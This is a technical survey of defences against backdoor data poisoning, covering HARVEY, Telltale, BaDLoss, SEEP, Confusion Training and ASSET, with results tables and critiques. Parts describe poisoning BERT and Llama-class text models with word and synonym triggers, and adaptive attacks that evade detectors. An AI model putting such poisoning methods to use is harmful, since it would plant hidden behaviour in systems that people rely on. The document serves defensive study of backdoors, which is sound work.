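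Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) point out in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* that the best threshold also depends on the attack. If $\gamma$ is too low, the method doesn't suppress the backdoor enough, and if it is too high, the network can't learn the clean images properly. When they retested ABL, they tried six values of $\gamma$ and reported the best result, which a real defender couldn't do without knowing the attack. Even so, ABL left an ASR of nearly 100% for Blend on Tiny-ImageNet. Its success also depends on the network. For WaNet on GTSRB, the ASR was nearly 100% with one of the two networks tested and below 6% with the other.

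### HARVEY: learning the backdoor to find the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger's own method, HARVEY, doesn't try to get a good split from a single training run. It trains a network to learn the backdoor and as little else as possible, then uses that network to find the poison. Like ABL, it needs control of the training but no clean reference set. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data for 20 epochs. Treat the half with the lowest loss as suspect and the other half as clean.
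2. Start a new network and train it on the suspect half for ten epochs, with ABL's modified loss and a threshold of 0.01.
3. Make the network unlearn the presumed clean images, by raising its loss for one epoch on those it labels correctly.
4. Compute the loss of every image in the dataset and split the data again. Train the same network further on the half of the new suspect set with the lowest loss, and repeat steps 3 and 4, for 20 rounds in all.
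5. Check the final suspect set with the network from the first round, and return the images with a high loss to the clean set.
6. Train the final classifier from scratch on the clean set.

In the running example, the first suspect set has 25,000 images. If it contains nearly all the poisoned images, its poisoning rate is about 2%, compared with 1% in the full dataset. Training the network on this set strengthens the backdoor, and unlearning the other half makes the network worse at classifying ordinary images. As a result, poisoned images make up more of the low-loss samples in the next round. In a test with Blend, the split stabilised after about ten rounds.

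But the repetition also biases the network so strongly towards the target class that, by the last round, most *clean* airplanes have a low loss too. Step 5 goes back to the first-round network because it still separates these airplanes from the poison. To keep the network from forgetting a class completely, Zhao and Wressnegger add a few low-loss samples from any class that has nearly vanished from the training subset.

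To split the data, HARVEY uses reverse cross-entropy, which for a sample $x$ with label $y$ reduces to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}} = C\,\big(1 - p(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The threshold is $C/2$, so an image counts as suspect if the network gives its label a probability above 50%. This is a natural cut-off that requires no tuning. Zhao and Wressnegger credit reverse cross-entropy with much of the method's precision, because clean accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.5 points when they used ordinary cross-entropy instead. But they gave ordinary cross-entropy a threshold of 5.0, which makes every image suspect if its label gets more than 0.7%. Both losses depend only on $p(y\mid x)$ and rank the images in the same order. A cross-entropy threshold of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ would split them in exactly the same way, so the advantage lies in the threshold and not in the loss function.

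### How well HARVEY filters

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks: BadNets, Trojan, Blend, WaNet, a clean-label attack and IAB, whose trigger varies from image to image. The poisoning rate was 10%, except in the clean-label attack, which altered half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and all of it on Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR above 99.9%.

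| Attack | TPR of HARVEY | Precision of HARVEY | ASR, ABL | ASR, HARVEY | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, ABL | Clean accuracy, HARVEY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 55.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 93.8% | 90.7% | 93.3% |
| Trojan | 99.8% | 74.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 93.6% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| Blend | 100% | 69.8% | 6.6% | 0.6% | 94.0% | 87.7% | 93.4% |
| Clean-label | 99.9% | 60.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 94.3% | 79.4% | 93.5% |
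| IAB | 100% | 67.6% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 67.4% | 55.8% | 1.2% | 93.4% | 88.7% | 93.6% |

We would expect an ASR of about 1% even without a backdoor. Zhao and Wressnegger measured ASR only on images from classes other than the target, and a network that mislabels 7% of its test images, spread evenly over nine wrong classes, would put just under 1% of them in the target class. The 73 WaNet images that HARVEY missed were evidently too few to plant a working backdoor.

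The results on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet were similar. Across 30 combinations of attack, dataset and network, HARVEY's TPR was always above 97% and the ASR after retraining was always below 2%. Precision ranged from 50% to 99.5%, and the highest values were on Tiny-ImageNet.

Where precision is lower, HARVEY discards many clean images. In the BadNets row, it flagged about 4,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones, an FPR of 8.8%. Losing them hardly affected the classifier. But if the FPR stayed the same at a poisoning rate of 1%, only about a tenth of the flagged images would be poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger report that HARVEY also removes backdoors at lower poisoning rates, but they give only ASR and clean accuracy for those tests.

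On clean datasets, HARVEY lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Without knowing how many images it flagged in those datasets, a defender can't tell whether a large suspect set is a sign of an attack. HARVEY is therefore better suited to purifying data than to deciding whether someone has poisoned it.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested an adaptive attacker who adds easy clean samples to compete with the poison. The ASR stayed at or below 2.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 88–92%. Training on CIFAR-10 took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 hours without a defence.

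### Testing whether poison is learned first

HARVEY can recover from a rough first split, but not from one that is mostly wrong. If poisoned images had a higher loss than most clean images after the initial training, the suspect half would contain few of them, and the later rounds would have little to amplify. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a check on the premise that poisoned images have unusually low loss early in training. It studies six attacks by measuring what a network's representations contain during training.

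Their measure is mutual information, which expresses how much one variable reveals about another. For discrete variables $X$ and $T$, it is

$$I(X;T) = \sum_{x,t} p(x,t)\,\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}.$$

Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent, and it can't exceed the uncertainty in either one. For example, if 10% of images carry a trigger, the uncertainty about whether a given image has one is $-0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.9\ln 0.9 \approx 0.325$. The image determines whether the trigger is present, so the mutual information between the image and the trigger's presence has the same value. Liu and colleagues checked their estimator on this case and got 0.321.

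$X$ is the image and $T$ is its representation in the last hidden layer. An ordinary network gives every image a slightly different representation, so $T$ identifies the image exactly and the mutual information $I(X;T)$ never changes. Liu and colleagues therefore add random noise to the activations, which makes very similar representations indistinguishable. $I(X;T)$ then roughly reflects how many distinct groups the samples form. They compute it separately for each class and, within the target class, separately for clean and poisoned images.

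Under BadNets with 10% poison, $I(X;T)$ rises quickly at first, then falls as the network discards unneeded details. It is consistently higher for the target class than for the other classes, entirely because of the poisoned samples. These images come from many classes, and the network encodes some of their original content as well as the trigger. In two-dimensional plots, they form their own cluster early in training, and this cluster later splits into smaller ones.

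The other attacks look different:

- *Blend.* The poisoned images also form a tight, separate cluster early on. But the network soon discards nearly everything about them except the trigger, so their $I(X;T)$ drops almost to zero and the target class as a whole ends up looking like any other.
- *WaNet.* The poisoned images start out mixed with clean ones, because warping leaves most of their content intact. They separate only later, when the network begins to discard information, and their cluster stays loose.
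- *Label-consistent attack.* This is a clean-label attack that disturbs the image's own features before adding a patch. Its poisoned images start out scattered among the clean clusters and gradually merge into the target class.

Liu and colleagues conclude that backdoor samples show an early acceleration in training. Their plots for BadNets and Blend fit this conclusion, but those for the other two attacks suggest the opposite. If a warped frog's representation lies among those of clean frogs, the network will probably classify it as a frog, and its loss under the label "airplane" will be high. That would help explain why ABL did badly against WaNet in some of Zhao and Wressnegger's tests. But this evidence is indirect because Liu and colleagues didn't measure loss, and a two-dimensional plot may not show a separation that exists in 512 dimensions.

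The two studies seem to disagree about the label-consistent attack. Li and colleagues found that, for this type of attack, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. The difference may be due to the amount of poison. Li and colleagues report a poisoning rate of 10% of the training set, which on CIFAR-10 would mean every image in the target class, while Liu and colleagues poisoned a quarter of that class.

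The target class is also harder to detect at lower poisoning rates. When Liu and colleagues lowered the rate to 1%, or to 10% of the target class for the label-consistent attack, the final $I(X;T)$ of the target class was nearly the same as that of the other classes under all four attacks.

They also combined the differences between the target class and the other classes over training into a single score. At 10% poison, BadNets had the lowest score of the six attacks (0.28), and FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies, had the highest (0.55). By this measure, BadNets is the best hidden, even though ABL isolated its poison perfectly. A defender who monitored only mutual information would thus miss some attacks that are obvious from the loss.

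Training with differential privacy can give poison the higher loss. DBD, a 2022 defence that Zhao and Wressnegger used for comparison, tries to do the same by first training the network without labels, so that it can't learn a link between the trigger and the target class. It then trains the last layer with labels for ten epochs. Clean images should now be easier to fit than poisoned ones, so DBD treats the half of the data with the highest loss as suspect. On Tiny-ImageNet, this half contained less than 5% of the poison under every attack, compared with about 50% for a random half. The poisoned images still had the lower loss, so DBD kept nearly all of them as clean.

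## Telltale and SEEP: records kept over the whole of training

ABL, HARVEY and DBD sort samples by their loss at particular moments in training. Their designers had to decide in advance whether poisoned samples would have a lower or a higher loss than clean ones at that moment, and DBD shows how badly this can go wrong. A whole loss trajectory can separate samples that a single value can't, because two samples may reach the same loss by different routes. These two trajectories are invented:

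| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sample B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Both end at 0.01 and average 0.025, so no threshold on the final or average loss can separate them. But A's loss falls steadily, while B's jumps up and down. If we treat each trajectory as a point with four coordinates, the points are $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} \approx 0.028$ apart.

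Records of training only help a defender if poisoned samples behave differently from clean ones during training. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, plotted loss trajectories on CIFAR-10 under three attacks. With an ordinary patch trigger, poisoned images had lower loss than clean ones throughout training. With a source-specific backdoor, the losses overlapped and the poisoned images often had the higher loss. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the poisoned images had the higher loss throughout, so ABL would probably find none of the 25.

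The trajectories of poisoned and clean images differ under all three attacks, but the defender could not predict the direction of the difference. The trajectories are also noisy. When Gao and colleagues plotted individual trajectories for the patch attack in two dimensions, the poisoned images were scattered among the clean ones.

### How Telltale works

Telltale, the detector that Gao and colleagues propose, is meant for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it on. Such a company wants to clean the data once, for whatever its customers do with it, and may have no samples it can trust. The method has five steps:

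1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way and record the loss of every sample at every epoch.
2. Watch the average loss on held-out validation data. Once it has barely changed for several epochs, train for a fixed number of further epochs, and keep only this last part of each trajectory.
3. Compress the shortened trajectories with an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one value at a time. It learns together with a decoder, and the defender then keeps only the encoder, which does the compressing.
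4. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, and record the amplitude and phase of each wave.
5. Group the results with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN, and remove the poisoned samples if there are any.

For a sequence $x_0, \dots, x_{N-1}$, the Fourier transform computes

$$X_k = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} x_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/N}.$$

The amplitude $|X_k|$ measures how strongly the sequence contains a wave with $k$ cycles, and the phase gives the point in the cycle where that wave starts. $|X_0|$ is the sum of the losses, which is 0.10 for both samples in the invented example. The slow wave, with one cycle in four epochs, has an amplitude of 0.028 for A and 0 for B. The fast wave, which changes direction every epoch, has an amplitude of 0.02 for A and 0.06 for B. If B's losses came in the order 0.01, 0.04, 0.01, 0.04, the phase would change but the amplitudes would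 not.

The Fourier transform adds no information, since we can recover the sequence from it exactly. It also multiplies the distance between any two sequences by $\sqrt{N}$, so relative distances change only when we split the complex results into amplitude and phase. A wave with very small amplitude has a phase between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, just as a strong one does, so small but regular differences can count for much more than they did in the raw losses. This may be why the step helps. Telltale, though, applies the transform to the encoder's output rather than to the losses, so the waves don't correspond directly to rises and falls in loss.

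DBSCAN finds dense regions. With the settings that Gao and colleagues use, a sample counts as part of a dense region if at least four samples lie within a distance of 5. Dense regions that touch form one group, and samples outside every group are outliers. The defender doesn't have to specify the number of groups. Clean data should form a single group, while poisoned samples should form a separate dense group or be outliers. This step needs no clean reference set, but it assumes that most of the data is clean and that clean trajectories resemble each other.

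With two-means clustering instead of DBSCAN, Telltale still found 97% of the poison in an attacked dataset, but it flagged 51% of the images in a clean one.

### Why the early epochs hurt

Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on loss trajectories concentrated on the start of training, but Telltale discards the early epochs. In the BadNets test, Gao and colleagues trained for 120 epochs and used only the last 28.

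They checked this choice by also running the method on full trajectories. The TPR fell from 99.9% to 90.2% and the FPR rose from 0.17% to 2.1% for BadNets, while for Narcissus the TPR fell from 96% to 84% and the FPR rose from 0.61% to 4.3%. Losses early in training are large and vary widely even among clean images, which probably obscures the differences between clean and poisoned ones.

The other steps seem even more important. For a universal backdoor with 1% poison, leaving out the encoder lowered the TPR to 85% and raised the FPR to 35%. Leaving out the Fourier transform gave 83% and 40%, and leaving out both gave 69% and 47%. Some of this decline in performance may come from DBSCAN's fixed radius of 5, since a distance of 5 means something different after each change. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they adjusted the radius.

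### Images, sound, text and age estimates

Telltale uses only losses, so it works on any data and any task that has a loss for each sample. The table shows most of the tests.

| Data | Attack | Poisoning rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | ISSBA (sample-specific) | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
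| CIFAR-10 | Source-specific, with 2% cover samples | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Narcissus (clean-label) | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend, with 0.3% cover samples | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Source-specific, with 2% cover samples | 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| Spoken commands | Added sound | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | Added noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
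| Film reviews | Misspelled word | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Questions by topic | Added word | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Age from a photograph | Patch | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The last row is a regression task, in which the network predicts a number instead of a class, so detectors that examine one class at a time can't be used. The attacker wanted the network to predict an age of 50 for every face with the trigger. Telltale found all of the roughly 41 poisoned photographs among 4,113 and flagged about two clean ones. The text and audio networks were small and trained from scratch, so these rows are weak evidence about large language models.

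Gao and colleagues claim a detection accuracy, their name for the TPR, of at least 95.52% and an FPR of at most 0.61% in all their evaluations. Both limits come from the Narcissus test, where the TPR is 96.00% in the text and 95.52% in a chart. However, their own results show a lower TPR for spoken digits, for questions and for Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to mix poisoned and clean representations. They also show a higher FPR for ImageNet, for Adaptive-Blend and for clean CIFAR-10 data. These differences are small, and detection performance is still high for a method with no clean reference set. Telltale also did better than ASSET and Confusion Training, two detectors from 2023 that need one.

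With Narcissus, Telltale flagged 24 of the 25 poisoned images (a TPR of 96%) but also about 305 clean ones (an FPR of 0.61%), for a precision of 7%. With BadNets, its precision was about 86%. On the clean dataset, it flagged 620 images (an FPR of 1.24%), more than the roughly 580 it flagged under the BadNets attack. One therefore can't tell from the number of flagged images whether anyone attacked the data, and a company that treated that number as proof of an attack might accuse an honest contributor.

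In Gao and colleagues' WaNet test, Telltale missed 67 of 2,500 poisoned images. The backdoored network didn't assign 40 of these to the target class, so there was no reason to expect their trajectories to look unusual. The other 27 did follow the backdoor, and Gao and colleagues don't report an ASR after retraining. Telltale flagged 104 clean images, 61 of which the network misclassified, so the method apparently also picks up clean samples that are hard to fit.

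### Several attackers at once

All these tests involve one attack at a time, but a large dataset scraped from the web could contain poison from several attackers acting independently. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) tested defences in this situation, and believed they were the first to do so. They applied seven attacks at once to CIFAR-10 and six to GTSRB, each with its own target class, poisoning about 8% of CIFAR-10 and about 10% of GTSRB. The networks learned nearly all the backdoors. The average ASR was 81% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on GTSRB, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

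*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trigger phrases, each with a poisoning rate of 3%, also coexisted in one language model without making it worse on other inputs.

The attacks also affected each other. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 1% when it was the only attack, but 93% when the others were present. Alex and colleagues suspect that another attack, which placed a patch in the same corner of the image, trained the network to respond to that corner. On CIFAR-10, however, the single-pixel trigger's ASR fell from 67% alone to 35% with the other attacks present.

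Their own detector, BaDLoss, compares loss trajectories with those of samples known to be clean. The defender adds 250 verified images to the training data and trains for 30 epochs, recording every loss. The score of a sample with trajectory $s_i$ is its average distance to the 50 most similar clean trajectories:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\,\in\,\mathrm{NN}_{50}(s_i)} \lVert s_i - g\rVert_2.$$

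Using only the nearest 50 matters because clean images also differ from one another. A hard but clean image lies far from the easy ones but can still get a low score if it resembles the other hard ones. The defender then discards the 40% of samples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch.

Unlike ABL, BaDLoss doesn't rely on the network learning poisoned images quickly. Alex and colleagues found that networks learned some triggers faster than clean images and others more slowly. On CIFAR-10, even the same trigger, a random pattern blended into the image, was harder to learn than clean images at a low poisoning rate and easier at a high one. At some rate in between, the poisoned images' trajectories might look normal, which would make them hard to detect with BaDLoss.

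The table shows the average ASR after each defence. The columns for single attacks average over separate runs with one attack each.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, single attacks | CIFAR-10, seven at once | GTSRB, single attacks | GTSRB, six at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
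| Spectral Signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| ABL, with removal instead of unlearning | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

A second attack can help the first evade Neural Cleanse. For each class, this method searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign any image to that class, and it flags classes for which this change is much smaller than the median. On CIFAR-10, seven of the ten classes were targets, so the median came from an attacked class. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Neural Cleanse also failed on GTSRB, where only six of the 43 classes were targets. Simultaneous attacks also make the loss jump during training, so BaDLoss ignores any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the recent average.

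The comparison favours BaDLoss because it discarded 40% of the data, while Alex and colleagues let Spectral Signatures and their version of ABL remove only 15%. On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss removed 20,000 images when about 4,000 were poisoned, so it discarded at least a third of the clean images. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. A clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and a frequency-based attack on GTSRB also partly survived, with ASRs of 34% and 49% respectively. Alex and colleagues also warn that the method may discard too many images from small classes, whose trajectories are less stable.

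These results are from 2024, but the problem remains open. SCR (2026) detects attacks with a single target class, and Yang and colleagues leave multiple targets to future work.

### SEEP: a few certain cases, then their neighbours

Telltale and BaDLoss try to find all the poisoned samples from their training trajectories. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the training record only to find a few samples that are almost certainly poisoned, then looks for the rest among their neighbours in representation space. It works with text classifiers, mainly BERT, a language model from 2018, which it trains for just three epochs on the suspect data.

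For each sample, SEEP records the probability $p$ that the network gives to the sample's label after each of the $E$ epochs, and computes

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1 - p_e(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

A probability of 0.9 contributes 10 to the sum, 0.99 contributes 100 and 0.999 contributes 1,000. A hypothetical sample with probabilities 0.50, 0.99 and 0.999 therefore has a much higher $\mu$ than one with 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 (367 against 34), even though its average probability is lower (0.83 against 0.97). This gives high scores to samples with extreme confidence, which a backdoored network tends to have on poisoned samples. But the most confident epoch can outweigh the others, so $\mu$ keeps much less of the trajectory's shape than Telltale does.

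The rest of the method works as follows:

1. Take the 1% of samples with the highest $\mu$ as seeds.
2. Compute the representation of every sample in the last hidden layer of the trained network.
3. For each sample flagged so far, flag its five nearest neighbours among the samples not yet flagged.
4. Measure how densely the seeds surround these new samples, using a density estimate that places a small bell curve on each seed. Repeat step 3 until the average density falls below a fixed threshold.
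5. Remove all flagged samples and retrain.

As He and colleagues write the algorithm, it flags the last batch even though its density is too low, which may cause some of SEEP's false positives. SEEP needs no clean reference set and no estimate of the amount of poison. It does need latent separability, because otherwise the search would spread from poisoned samples into clean ones.

He and colleagues used four datasets: film reviews (SST-2), possibly offensive tweets (OLID), news articles (AG News) and pairs of questions and sentences (QNLI). They tested four triggers on each: rare words, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a pattern of synonym substitutions called LWS. The poisoning rate was 20%, far above the rates in most image tests. The table gives averages over the four attacks. Its last column gives the baseline, the ASR of a network trained on clean data.

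| Dataset | TPR | FPR | ASR, no defence | ASR, SEEP | ASR, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.6% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| OLID | 98.3% | 5.9% | 98.5% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| AG News | 99.7% | 13.4% | 99.7% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| QNLI | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

Most of the 50% on OLID is ordinary misclassification, so the AG News result is more worrying. SEEP found 99.4% of the LWS samples there, but the retrained network still had an ASR of 20%, against 1.3% for a clean one. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the 0.6% it missed comes to about 130 articles. The FPR on AG News was also high, at 23% for the fixed-sentence trigger, so nearly half of the flagged articles were clean, though clean accuracy fell by only about one point.

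### Does SEEP need both steps?

To test the seeds alone, He and colleagues ranked all samples by their training record and removed as many as SEEP had. This worked almost as well as the full method against the fixed-sentence trigger, with an ASR of 4.1% instead of 2.3% on SST-2. It failed against LWS, where the ASR was 95.6% on SST-2 and 48.8% on QNLI, compared with 29.4% and 15.6% for the full method. He and colleagues suggest that the network takes longer to connect a pattern of synonyms with the target class, so many LWS samples never stand out by their confidence, although they still lie close to the ones that do.

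The neighbour search depends on good seeds. When He and colleagues chose the seeds by average probability instead of $\mu$, a few clean samples were among them, and the search spread from those. Under LWS, the FPR rose from 5.7% to 46% on SST-2 and from 0.5% to 88% on QNLI. Activation clustering, which uses representations without seeds, missed 91% of the LWS samples on SST-2 and all of them on QNLI, even though it removed as many samples as SEEP did.

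Choosing the right seeds is hardest when little of the data is poisoned. SEEP takes 1% of the samples as seeds, so at a poisoning rate of 1% they can all be poisoned only if the ranking is perfect. At that rate, SEEP reduced the ASR of LWS on QNLI from 95% to 30%, while at higher rates the ASR with SEEP was 14% to 16%. With ABL, which also starts from a small isolated sample, the ASR was 94% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 0.2% at 5%. He et al. attribute the weaker results of both defences at 1% to wrongly chosen seeds.

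SEEP also tests larger models, up to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. It lowered the ASR of LWS to 18% and 17% on SST-2 and to about 8% on QNLI, but the models were still only classifying texts into two classes. Later work studies models that generate text. *GradSentry* (2026) filters the fine-tuning data of large language models by the spectral entropy of each sample's gradients, a training signal that is neither a loss nor a representation.

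## Confusion Training: retraining that leaves only the backdoor learnable

Telltale, BaDLoss and SEEP leave training unchanged and look for differences in the records it produces. Whether such a difference appears depends largely on the attack, and an attacker can choose one that leaves little trace. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that defenders who work this way waste their main advantage. The attacker has to hand over the data before training starts, so the defender can then alter the data and the training as often as they like, and the attacker can't respond. The network that examines the data can also be a poor classifier, as long as it treats poisoned samples differently from clean ones.

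Qi and colleagues also make this argument formally. If a defender can choose the training procedure as well as the decision rule, the best achievable TPR at an acceptable FPR can't fall, because ordinary training is still one of the options. But this is true by definition, and it doesn't help the defender choose a procedure.

ABL and HARVEY also change the training, but both work only if the network learns poisoned samples more easily than clean ones. Confusion Training (Qi et al., USENIX Security 2023) instead makes the clean samples impossible to fit.

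### How Confusion Training works

The defender needs the suspect data and a small clean reference set, which has 2,000 images by default and doesn't need labels. One round works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Let a network trained in this way on the full dataset label the clean reference images.
3. Train for another 6,000 steps. In each step, combine a batch of suspect images, which keep their labels, with a batch of reference images, which get random wrong labels.
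4. Check which suspect images the network still assigns to their own labels.

With $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$ for the suspect images and their labels, $x'$ for the reference images and $y^*$ for their random labels, the loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\ell\big(\tilde y, F(\tilde x)\big) + (\lambda - 1)\,\ell\big(y^*, F(x')\big)}{\lambda}.$$

Qi and colleagues set $\lambda = 20$, so the wrong labels count 19 times as much as the labels in the suspect data.

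In CIFAR-10, the suspect batches train the network to label a clean airplane "airplane", with a weight of 1/20. The reference batches train it to label airplanes as anything else, with a weight of 19/20 spread over nine classes. If the network can't distinguish the airplanes in one set from those in the other, the loss is lowest when it gives "airplane" a probability of 5% and every other class about 10.6%, so it will predict some other class. But no reference image contains the trigger, so no reference label contradicts the link between the trigger and the target class, "airplane". The network can still use that link to lower the loss on poisoned images, so it keeps assigning them to the target class.

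The random labels change at every step. If they stayed the same, the network could memorise both sets of images and would then predict the given label of every suspect image. Leaving out the correct label also reduces false alarms, because a network that guessed at random among ten classes would match the labels of about 10% of clean images, or nearly 5,000 in the running example.

### Six rounds of distillation

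One round is rarely enough, so Qi and colleagues repeat the procedure six times on less and less data. After each of the first five rounds, they rank all the suspect images by loss and keep only those with the lowest loss for the next round. The second round uses half the dataset, and the later ones use a fifth, a twenty-fifth, a fiftieth and a hundredth. In the running example, if all 500 poisoned images survive each cut, their share changes like this:

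| Round | Images in training | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 2% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 25% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 6 | 500 | 100% |

The ranking always covers the whole dataset, so an image that drops out after one round can return after the next. HARVEY concentrates the poison in a similar way.

The rounds probably matter most when there are many classes. With GTSRB's 43 classes, the calculation above still gives the correct label 5% but each wrong label only 2.3%, so a single round would leave clean images correctly classified. In later rounds, few clean images remain in the suspect data to support the correct labels.

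After the sixth round, the defender checks every image in the original dataset, but only flags images in classes that look poisoned. To find these classes, Qi and colleagues compress the representations to two dimensions and split each class into images the network still assigns to their label and those it doesn't. A class is suspect if two bell curves, one for each group, fit it much better than a single curve.

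### The original results

Qi and colleagues tested eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. For each attack, they tried to use the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high ASR. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, this was 0.3%, or 150 images. The table compares the TPR of Confusion Training with that of SPECTRE on the more difficult attacks. SPECTRE had an advantage because it was given the poisoning rate.

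| Attack | CIFAR-10, SPECTRE | CIFAR-10, Confusion Training | GTSRB, SPECTRE | GTSRB, Confusion Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (clean-label) | 99.0% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |
| WaNet | 88.7% | 96.5% | 0% | 99.6% |
| TaCT (source-specific) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 77.8% | 96.0% | 0% | 94.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 90.2% | 96.2% | 0% | 98.3% |

Across all attacks on both datasets, Confusion Training had a TPR of at least 94% and an FPR of at most 3.5%. Models retrained on the purified data had an ASR of at most 3.7%.

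Even so, precision was sometimes low. In the Adaptive-Blend test on CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found about 144 of the 150 poisoned images but also flagged about 1,745 clean ones, so its precision was under 8%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged 2.2% of the images, or about 1,100.

The number of false alarms also depends on the size of the clean reference set. With 250 images, the FPR was between 2% and 21% under attack and 12.5% on clean data, probably because such a small set represents the clean images less well. The TPR was still at least 84%, and clean accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%. The method gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121. Qi and colleagues attribute this to those two networks being harder to train.

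The method also scaled well. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million images and 1% poison, it found at least 99.5% of the poisoned samples under three simple attacks, with an FPR of 0.1%. On 600,000 feature vectors from Windows programs, used for malware detection, it found at least 99.8%, with an FPR of about 3%.

### When the trigger depends on ordinary features

Confusion Training assumes that the network can still learn the backdoor after it has lost the ordinary features. This could fail if the backdoor depends on those features. Qi and colleagues tested an attack in which the trigger shifts each image to the next class, so the network has to recognise the original class before it can apply the backdoor. The true positive rate fell to 86.6%, and it was 83.6% for a trigger that only rotates the image. The attack success rate after retraining was still below 8% in both cases. Qi and colleagues also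 prove that the method works for a linear model with two classes and Gaussian data, but they note that this gives no guarantee for real networks.

Confusion Training fails more seriously on Narcissus, the clean-label attack that needs only 25 images. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *ASSET* that it missed the attack, which they attribute to the trigger being closely tied to the ordinary features of the target class. When the random labels break the link between those features and "airplane", they presumably break much of the backdoor too. Confusion Training found all the poison from two other clean-label attacks, so correct labels alone don't cause the failure.

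Pan and colleagues also complain that the method needs careful tuning and that its performance varies a lot with the poisoning rate. Qi and colleagues found much less variation in their tests at rates from 0.1% to 10%. The TPR was close to 100% for most attacks, though it dropped in some cases at 0.1% and, for Adaptive-Patch, at high rates too.

### ASSET: pushing the loss in opposite directions

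Pan and colleagues' detector, ASSET, also uses a small clean reference set without labels. It aims for a high loss on the poisoned samples and a low loss on the clean ones, the opposite of Confusion Training, which makes the network fit only the poisoned samples.

The defender lowers the loss on the reference set while raising the same loss on the whole suspect dataset. Most suspect samples are clean and resemble the reference set, so the two effects roughly cancel out for them. The poisoned samples resemble nothing in the reference set, so their loss only goes up.

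A simplified calculation shows why this is difficult when there is little poison. Let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate, and let $\ell_c$ and $\ell_p$ be the average losses on clean and poisoned samples. If both pushes have equal weight and the reference set represents the clean data perfectly, the defender minimises

$$\ell_c - \big[(1-\rho)\,\ell_c + \rho\,\ell_p\big] = \rho\,(\ell_c - \ell_p).$$

This rewards a low loss on clean samples and a high loss on poisoned ones, as intended, but the reward shrinks as the poisoning rate $\rho$ falls. At a poisoning rate of 1%, small differences between the reference set and the other clean samples could easily outweigh the reward. Pan and colleagues found that the simple version struggles at low poisoning rates and when the network learns poisoned samples about as slowly as clean ones. In these cases the upward push on the loss dominates, and all the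 suspect samples end up with a high loss.

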